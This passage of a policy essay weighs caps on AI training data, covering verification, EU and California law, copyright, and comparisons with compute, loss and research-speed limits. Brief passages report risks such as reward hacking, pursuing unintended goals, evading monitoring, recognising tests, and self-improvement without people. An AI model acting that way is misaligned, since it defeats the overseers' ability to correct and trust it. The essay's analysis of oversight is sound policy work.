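These tests work poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues tried them on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), and in most cases they barely beat random guessing. One reason is that the models are trained on a vast amount of text, and only a few times on each document, so any one document leaves little trace. Another is that documents outside the training data often resemble documents in it. For example, a news story that wasn't in the training data may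 share most of its sentences with one that was.

Stronger tests do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper trained comparison models to see how a model behaves with and without a given document in its training data. In practical settings, their test scored a document from the training data higher than one from outside it less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The largest model they tested had 1 billion parameters, and training comparison models for a leading system would be extremely expensive.

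Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* by combining weak evidence from many passages. This could help an inspector show that a developer used a particular collection of books, which would disprove a declaration that omitted the collection.

Estimating the size of the whole dataset is much harder. Suppose the developer took its text from a known pool of 100 trillion tokens, and a test flags half the documents in the training data and 30 per cent of those outside it. If the developer used 8 trillion unique tokens, the test would flag 31.6 per cent of a random sample from the pool. If it used 12 trillion, the test would flag 32.4 per cent. An error of one percentage point in the inspector's estimate of the 30 per cent false-alarm rate would be enough to hide the difference. The sample would also miss private documents and synthetic text, because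 the inspector wouldn't have copies to test.

### Which limit would be easiest to check?

The number of tokens processed is the easiest of the four quantities to verify. Verifiers can check it in two fairly independent ways, by replaying segments of training and by working back from compute, and the errors that are hardest to detect are too small to matter much. The use of a particular kind of data is the hardest to verify, because a small amount may be enough to break the rule and someone has to judge what each document contains.

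| Quantity | Best evidence | What the inspector needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Logs, replay and the compute check | Checkpoints, code, compute records, and the data for the segments chosen for replay |
| Data throughput | The same evidence, with reliable times | The same records, plus the activity of every chip if the limit covers the whole company |
| Unique tokens | A count of the dataset, with replay to confirm that the developer used it | The whole dataset, as well as the records for replay |
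| One kind of data | Classification of the text, with replay | The whole dataset, and often where the text came from |

Throughput is nearly as easy to verify as tokens processed if the limit applies to a single run, but a company-wide limit would require inspectors to account for all the company's chips. Verifying a cap on unique tokens requires much more access, since inspectors must compare documents to find duplicates. For a limit on one kind of data, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns of tokens, having an AI model read the text, or asking the developer to show where a random sample came from. Showing the source would be difficult for synthetic text, because the developer might have to hand over the program that wrote it, and inspectors would have to check that program too.

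Every thorough check also requires the inspector to handle trade secrets. Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have approved and that is cut off from the outside world. The developer would first give the inspector only hashes, then load the matching data, code and checkpoints onto the cluster. The cluster would run the checks and release only the results. Its chips would need to be similar enough to the developer's to repeat parts of the training.

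A regulator checking a company in its own country could start sooner. It could demand the logs and checkpoints, interview staff separately, and have the company replay randomly chosen segments of the training run under supervision, with penalties for false declarations. These measures would probably catch a developer that processed 12 trillion tokens and declared 8 trillion, though nobody has published a test on a run close to that size. Rival governments would have less reason to trust each other's records or staff. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around checks on chips until the technology improves considerably.

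## Laws, data suppliers and cross-border enforcement

An inspector can examine a developer's logs only if the law gives them access. The EU already has some of the necessary legal powers, though it does not limit how much data a developer may use.

### Dataset size in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk", so it places extra duties on them. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, also allows the European Commission to designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

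Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. In the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024, the second criterion is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". The others are the number of parameters, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's reach among businesses and the number of users.

The annex sets no token count above which a model is considered risky. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so no single number is decisive. The annex also doesn't specify whether repeated passes over the data count, although counting them made a large difference for Model G.

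The developer of a designated model must assess and reduce the model's risks, but may train it on any amount of data. The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII on its own, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It could therefore probably add a token threshold for designation without a new law, but a cap on training data would need new legislation.

The Act also requires most developers to keep a record of how many data points their training data contains. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand to see this record. Formal requests include a warning about possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These records could help a regulator choose a realistic cap, although "data point" is as vague here as in the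 policies that Gupta and colleagues criticised.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

The public learns much less. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training data, but the template reports size only in three wide bands. A developer could increase its training text from 11 trillion tokens to 110 trillion and still report the same band.

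The European Commission asks for more detail about sources. A developer must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of its public data of the same type. It must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, and say whether it used its customers' data. It must also name any AI models on the market that it used to write synthetic data, which a regulator would need to know to count a teacher model's data. It doesn't have to reveal the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

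A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. This works for disclosure, because readers can look up the summary of the original model's training data. But if a cap followed the same rule, ten companies could take turns training one model on another 50 trillion tokens in total, while each reported only 5 trillion.

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five summaries and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four of the five met the legal standard, including those for the open models SmolLM and Apertus, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model did not. If small teams can produce a good summary, cost is a poor excuse for the largest companies. However, the deadline for their models released before August 2025 is August 2027.

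The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation, but the AI Office still gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that publishes no summary can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

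The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about 20 companies were asked about copyright and training data and about 10 were asked about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the first group alone at more than 30, but that is probably the total for both groups. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and a cap on training data would need one too.

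California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers that offer generative AI to Californians must publish a summary of their datasets that covers where the data came from, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work, and how many data points it contains. Developers may give that number as a range, and the law sets no standard unit, so one company could count documents and another tokens. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

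Neither the EU law nor the California law caps training data. The EU uses dataset size to help classify models and inform the public, and California uses it only for disclosure.

### Websites that shut AI companies out

Many website owners have tried to restrict the supply of data themselves. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, examined 14,000 web domains in 2024 and found a sharp rise in restrictions on AI. Many of these restrictions are in robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages they may copy, but no law requires crawlers to obey it. Restrictions in websites' terms of service, which courts can enforce, were more common. BetaKit reported that 45 to 55 per cent of the websites in three widely used datasets had such terms.

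Website owners had restricted 25.9 per cent of the data for OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3 per cent for Anthropic's and 4.9 per cent for those of Cohere, a smaller Canadian company. Owners often have to name each crawler they want to block, so a less well-known company can collect text that its larger rivals are asked not to collect.

Website owners have since gained stronger tools. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for around a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. But TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13 per cent of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent at the end of 2024. Some of these bots were fetching pages to answer users' questions rather than to train models.

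Shayne Longpre, who led the 2024 audit, expected developers that respected robots.txt to end up with worse models. Dongyang Fan and colleagues tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without text from websites that had opted out. Leaving that text out hardly affected the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The Swiss developers of Apertus had a policy of respecting such opt-outs but still reported 17 trillion text tokens for Apertus 1.5.

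There is no good evidence that these restrictions have slowed progress in the leading models. The largest disclosed datasets kept growing after the audit, from about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Progress might have been faster without the restrictions, but the leading companies publish too little about their data for anyone to tell.

But this is weak evidence against a cap. A developer asked not to crawl a website can use an older copy, buy a licence or ignore the request, and none of these would help it under a cap that counted every token. The experience does show that restricting access to text is a poor way to limit the total number of tokens used in training.

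### What copyright rulings have cost developers

Levine (2025), in *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright*, counted at least 39 active American lawsuits against AI developers over copyrighted training material as of March 2025. He warned that the damages could bankrupt many companies. The outcomes depend largely on fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission.

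The early rulings were mixed. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. That June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Two days later, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that authors with better evidence could often win.

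Anthropic then settled its case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If a typical book has 130,000 tokens, these books contain about 65 billion tokens, and the settlement comes to about 2.3 cents per token. At that price, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $350 billion, so copyright could limit training data effectively.

But Anthropic was paying because it had pirated the books. The judge had also found that it could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $20 a copy, the same 500,000 books would have cost $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. On that reading of the law, copyright makes data somewhat more expensive but doesn't limit how much a rich company can buy.

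None of these cases took a leading model off the market. A ruling less favourable to developers on appeal could change that, but copyright exists to protect authors, so a court that found for them would probably award money or require licences. In either case, a company that could afford to pay could still add data.

### Checks on data vendors and hidden markers

A government could also act through businesses that supply data, such as publishers that license their archives and companies like Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell examples written or graded by people. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that vendors verify the identity of developers who request certain datasets and disclose it to the government, much as banks check their customers.

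These checks would miss most training data, because developers collect web text themselves or download it for free. They would be more useful for expert answers and other specialised material, which is valuable in small quantities and expensive to produce. Vendors' sales records could also help an inspector find undeclared data. If a developer declares 2 trillion unique tokens but its suppliers' invoices list a large collection missing from the declaration, the inspector would know to look for that collection.

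Under a canary token scheme, the owner of a sensitive document would insert a random string into it and register the string with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers to remove any text that contains the string. If a finished model could complete the string, the regulator would have good evidence that the developer had trained on the document.

A similar marker has failed before. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has a fixed string in its files so that developers can keep the tests out of training data. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's technical report that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data anyway. A dishonest developer could delete the strings or have a model paraphrase the text. Markers also can't show how much data a developer used, because a regulator who finds one learns only about the marked document.

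Hausenloy and colleagues also want developers and vendors to secure their datasets and the programs that generate synthetic data. Better security would make it harder for a capped developer to obtain a rival's carefully filtered text, but it would not limit the use of text that everyone already has.

### The copying objection

The central objection to controlling data is that it is easy to copy, which Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can reliably recall copies once they spread, and people can move data secretly on hard drives or through encrypted connections.

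Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 16 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 64 terabytes of text, which fits on four 20-terabyte hard drives. By Shavit's figures, the training run would take about 1,200 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed for a year. Customs officers might notice the chips but would have little chance of noticing the drives. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists the need for specialised hardware among the reasons for regulating compute.

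A defender of caps can reply that a cap limits how much text a developer runs through a model, which takes chips, so it doesn't need to control who has the text. A company could own every book and still comply by training on only some of them. This reply is strongest for a cap on tokens processed, the easiest limit to verify, and weakest for a ban on hazardous documents, because one leaked file may be enough to defeat the ban.

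If enforcing a data cap depends on the chips, the government has to monitor compute anyway, so the cap can't replace that monitoring.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

A regulator may discover a violation only after training has finished. One possible remedy is to make the company delete the model, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done on a smaller scale. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed from customers' photos.

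The FTC's power in that case came from laws against deceiving consumers. The agency could perhaps use the same power against a company that lied to the public about its training data, but training on too many tokens isn't deceptive in itself. An American cap would therefore need its own law, which would have to provide for deletion.

Deletion would be a much stronger deterrent than a modest fine, because the company would lose the capabilities it gained from the extra data. But if the imaginary developer processed 12 trillion tokens under a cap of 8 trillion, deletion could be excessive, because it would also destroy the lawful part of the work. A regulator could instead make the developer return to a checkpoint from before it reached the cap. Developers usually make smaller changes to the parameters towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle hasn't had that final stage. The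 developer might therefore go back to 7 trillion tokens and use the trillion left under the cap for that stage.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint wouldn't undo a breach of a cap on unique tokens if the developer had mixed in the extra text from the beginning, because every checkpoint would have been trained on it. No one can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. An order against a model would also have to cover models distilled from it, or the developer could keep most of what it had gained.

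### Training in another country

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers trained them, and a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A cap could work the same way. A company could train a model in any country, but could sell it in the EU only if it had stayed within the limit.

A cap on models sold in Europe would matter to most companies because Europe is a large market. But it would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own use, and a company's best model may be most valuable in its own research. A developer could also sell a capped model in Europe and an uncapped one elsewhere.

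Copyright law is harder to enforce across borders. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on its photographs, because it lacked evidence that the training took place there. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy.

A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google in a case before the EU's top court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), discusses whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The court may therefore leave the issue of training outside the EU undecided.

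Levine warns that strict American rules could drive developers to Japan or Singapore, and says China places few restrictions on training data for products used abroad. He is arguing for a copyright exemption, so he has reason to stress the danger. He also says American companies avoided pirated libraries for fear of lawsuits, although he concedes some used them. Court cases revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and that Meta had also used pirated libraries. The countries' laws did differ, but this changed companies' behaviour less than he suggests.

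A cap would make companies' threats to move abroad more serious, because they could not pay a licence fee to use the extra data lawfully. A defender of the cap could reply that only a few countries have enough chips for the largest training runs, so an agreement among them would solve most of the problem. The agreement would have to include both the United States and China, because if only one joined, its companies would be held to the cap while the other country's companies could train on as much data as they wanted.

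### Existing models and private data

Longpre told BetaKit that restrictions on web data do the most harm to small companies, academics, nonprofits and web archives. The largest AI companies can afford licences and have better crawlers. A cap on training tokens would be fairer in this respect, because a limit of 8 trillion would constrain a company that wanted to use 30 trillion but not a university that used 1 trillion.

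Established companies would still have an advantage under a token cap because they could keep using models they trained before it. If the cap were 1.5 trillion tokens, Meta could go on using Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion, but a new company could not legally train a model on that much data. Established companies also have private data that newcomers couldn't get, and a cap would make it more valuable. Google and Meta have years of records from their services, though privacy law restricts how they may use them.

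To reduce the first advantage, the law could count a model's past training when its owner trains it further, much as Sammet and Wale's tax does. A model already trained on 15 trillion tokens could then be trained no further, and it would gradually fall out of date. A government could also set a date by which companies had to withdraw their uncapped models, but this would fully remove only models kept on company servers. The advantage in private data is harder to remove. Making companies share this data would help their competitors but expose their customers' messages to many more people.

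A cap could also be unfair to people who speak less common languages. A developer with a fixed allowance would probably cut text in Welsh or Yoruba before English, because fewer customers would notice. The law could provide an extra allowance for such languages without weakening the cap much, since relatively little text exists in them. The allowance would have to cover only text that people had written in those languages, or developers would translate English books by machine to get around the limit.

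Countries without a leading AI company may object to any limit on training data or tokens. Virkkunen told reporters that Europe should speed up work on its own models so that it doesn't depend on American and Chinese ones. A cap imposed now would make it harder for Europe to catch up, unless the leading companies also had to give up the models they already have.

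## How data limits compare with limits on compute, measured loss and AI-run research

Most people who want to slow AI would limit something other than data. By late 2026, many were talking about "pacing the frontier". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says a pause stops AI progress and restarts it later, whereas pacing means choosing how fast AI progresses. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The main proposals would restrict compute, a model's measured loss, or the use of AI to speed up AI research.

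### The case for limiting compute

Chips are much easier to find and withhold than text. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses that much electricity is hard to hide. A country that stops a shipment of chips keeps them from the buyer, but seizing one copy of a dataset achieves little when other copies exist. Heim and colleagues call these properties detectability and excludability. They add that compute is easy to quantify and that only a few companies can make advanced chips.

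The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, applies this reasoning strictly. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover post-training, presumably because a developer could otherwise keep improving a large existing model. The main limit would have allowed Llama 3 8B (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP) but not DeepSeek-V3 (3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 500 times the limit.

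A much looser limit on compute might miss many models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit set at 10²⁶ FLOP, the main reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, would not have restricted most of them.

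### Better algorithms and post-training

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit over time, just as they weaken a token cap. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that progress not explained by extra compute was equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. After three years at that rate, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model that takes between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The limit would still be reasonably effective at the low end of that range but would have almost no effect at the high end.

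*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the usual reading of such estimates. Three sources suggest that the compute or cost needed for a given performance halves every 8, 6 or 7.5 months, but these figures don't all measure the same thing. Two are about training, and the essay argues that both are misleading. It accepts the other, which is about running finished models, and attributes it mostly to distillation, in which developers copy the abilities of ever better large models into small ones. If so, a strict compute limit would lose its effect more slowly than the usual figures imply. Small models would also improve more slowly, because developers couldn't train better large models to copy from.

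The restrictions on research that Scher and colleagues propose therefore seem necessary for a limit meant to last many years. But they are much harder to enforce, because researchers can test some ideas on a few machines.

OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* attributes this to new ways of training models to reason, which let OpenAI use more compute for post-training and less for pretraining. A limit on all training compute would cover gains from post-training, but it might be too loose while post-training used little compute. Epoch AI thought that post-training compute could keep growing at its recent pace for little more than a year. Once post-training makes up most of the total, tripling it nearly triples total training compute, so an overall limit restrains it quite well.

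### What a token cap adds to a compute cap

Under a compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute-optimal model has about 90 billion parameters and trains on 1.8 trillion tokens. A token cap of 2 trillion would still allow that model but would rule out smaller models trained on more text, such as one with 10 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. The smaller model has a higher loss but takes about a ninth as much compute to run, so the token cap would mainly make AI more expensive to use. A government might want that if it worried about millions of cheap copies as well as about the best model.

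A much lower token cap would also hold back the best model. With 500 billion tokens and the same compute, a developer could train a model with 333 billion parameters, and its loss in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues would be 1.974 instead of 1.960. But the government could get the same result without having to count tokens by lowering the compute cap to about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so a token cap mostly duplicates a compute cap as a way to slow the best models.

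A token cap has a greater effect when compute is plentiful, because extra parameters can make up for missing data only up to a point. It could therefore serve as a backstop if a compute limit were set too high or a company had hidden chips. A cap on unique tokens would add more to a compute limit, because a compute limit does not restrict the variety of the text and would make it harder to compensate for a small dataset.

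### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards, which developers normally keep secret. He calls loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices the model faces for each token. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as it would be about a coin toss.

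The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, which helps explain why these losses are far below the figure of about 1.9 in the scaling-law examples. The probabilities in the table are geometric averages and assume that the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

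| Loss | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 per cent | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40 per cent | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47 per cent | A model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent | Further major abilities, not yet known |

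Pachocki argues that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more surprises and thinks AI could help produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers could move to the next limit after reaching the milestone.

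He did not propose a value or a date for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he also did not specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. The choice of verifier seems the most important of these, because a company that wanted to train its next model would also want to believe that it had reached the milestone.

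### Why a loss limit covers more than a token cap

A token cap limits only the data term in the scaling-law formula, while a loss limit applies to the total. If the loss limit were 1.926 in the refit, a developer could train a model with 750 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, or one with about 80 billion parameters on 15 trillion. It could not train the 750-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, because the loss would fall to 1.884, below the limit.

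The difference matters most when training methods improve. If a new method made each token as useful as ten, a developer under a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens could reach a loss of 1.884, whereas the loss limit would still stop it at 1.926. This would be true whether people or AI systems had found the method. Pachocki says in Mint's *Explained* that the measure would be useful however much of the development companies automate.

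A loss limit is also fairly easy to obey, because developers measure loss throughout a run and can stop when they reach the limit. An auditor would need the pretrained model and suitable test text, but not the training data. The cryptographic method of Liang and colleagues could let a company prove its loss without handing over the model.

### Models that improve while their loss stays the same

The main objection to a loss limit is that it misses most of what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results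 from many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 on measured loss would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's models are a smaller example. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

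Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, except for GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the 2026 fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

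Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model without lowering its loss. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training brings them out. On that view, o3's abilities were already latent in its pretrained model, and a limit on loss would have restrained them during pretraining. He may be right, but his view would not have helped anyone choose a limit in 2023. A regulator would have had to guess how much more ability developers could draw out of a model like GPT-4, which turned out to be a great deal.

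He also proposes using "other measurements" alongside loss, so he and Kaplan are closer than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan would rely on tests of finished models, including whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI accelerates research, place outside auditors in companies, and make companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

Kaplan also worries that if a rule restricts only pretraining, developers will rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. This concern applies equally to a token cap. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which gives some support to the idea that more pretraining is safer. But this is weak evidence because it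 covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan warns that models have also become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not be real.

### Comparing losses between companies

Loss per token depends on the tokeniser. A company under a loss limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and it could achieve this by using longer tokens. The total error on a text would stay the same, so dividing it among fewer tokens would raise the average. SuperBPE, a tokeniser that merges whole phrases into single tokens, uses about a fifth fewer tokens for English text. If it saved as much on code, a model with a loss of 0.76 would score about 0.95, which is worse than GPT-4's score.

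There are good ways to compare the losses of models that use different tokenisers. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* adjusts each score for how many tokens the tokeniser splits the test text into. It assumes that the total information in the text stays the same, though some ways of splitting text may make prediction easier. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests counting bits per byte, which avoids tokens. He also showed that companies can compare scores directly if they share enough. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokeniser, and OpenAI let Microsoft test its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

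The choice of test text is harder to settle. OpenAI can't give its private code to every rival, and companies that train on more code would score better on a test made of code. A company that wanted a worse score could leave most code out of pretraining, take the measurement, and add the code in mid-training. Pachocki concedes that new methods can blur the line between training phases. A rule would therefore need to specify when to measure the loss, and an auditor should probably test several checkpoints on several kinds of text.

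The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, partly because OpenAI says its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the curve corrects for the change. If the new tokeniser used fewer tokens for the same code, some real progress wouldn't show up in the curve. But Anthropic's three Sonnet models also improved while their loss stayed flat, so a tokeniser change can't fully explain why loss and ability diverge.

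PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a different criticism from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model trained on many copies of a popular myth may predict it very well. This would be a serious fault in a test of truthfulness, but it matters less for a safety limit, because a model that repeats people's mistakes can still be dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges the broader problem that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about.

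His last caveat affects how to space the limits. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text, and as models approach it, each small reduction should bring a larger gain in ability. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove a sixth of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.40, but more than a third if it were 0.60. Evenly spaced limits could therefore permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

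### Slowing research that AI does itself

A limit on AI-run research would restrict the process that makes the other limits outdated. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. The public version of the report omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the pace will last.

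If the finding is right, a token cap could lose its effect much sooner. If algorithms improved twice as fast as usually estimated, better methods could make up for a tenfold cut in data in about 13 months instead of a little over two years.

The AI Futures Project would require companies to devote most of their compute to serving customers, and would impose a nine-month delay on new models. The first rule would restrict the experiments companies run to find better algorithms, which a token cap mostly leaves alone. However, it would limit only the share of compute used for research, so a company allowed to use a fifth of its chips for research would double its research compute whenever it doubled its total. The effect of the delay depends on whether it covers a company's own use of its models. If it does, and a new model is ready every three months, the models doing research will always be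 three generations behind the newest.

Any rule that limits capabilities research must define which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) exclude narrow safety work, narrow product development and access for outsiders. Counting everything an AI company does would be easier to apply, they argue, but would give companies no reason to spend their remaining compute on safety. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They think activities that use little compute can go uncounted, because small errors there make little difference to the total.

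That last choice makes sense for a limit on compute, but it would leave a gap in a limit on AI-run research. An AI system may use far less compute to think of a better training method than the experiments use to test it. The experiments would still count, so the gap matters only if good ideas become much more valuable than large tests.

### Waiting periods and a ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for AI legislation on 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He regards its five principles as a minimum. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. The outline also includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced by Anthropic's broader strategy of setting an example for its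 rivals. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its own race to superintelligence pushes others to race.

A waiting period slows research most when new models would speed it up a lot. Suppose a company must wait 90 days before using a new model for research, and the new model would double its research speed. In those 90 days, the company does only as much research as it could have done in 45 days with the new model, so it loses 45 days. If a generation normally took four months, it would now take about five and a half. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the company would lose 81 days. A token cap does not become more effective when models speed up research more, because faster research helps a developer find ways around the cap sooner.

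The rule would also be hard to enforce. An inspector can check when a company releases a model to the public, but internal use may begin with a few engineers trying an unfinished version. Access logs and staff interviews would help, as they would with a token cap. The company might also use people and older models to keep improving the new model during the wait, so a waiting period would slow the growth of its abilities without capping them.

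The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act, as its title indicates, targets a kind of system, which gives it a clearer purpose than any of the limits above. But nobody can test a model for superintelligence before it exists, and by then it may be too late to stop it. Enforcing a ban would probably require an earlier warning sign, such as training compute, loss or the speed of AI-run research. Token counts could be another sign, but a weaker one, because small models often train on as much text as large ones.

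### The effect on Chinese developers

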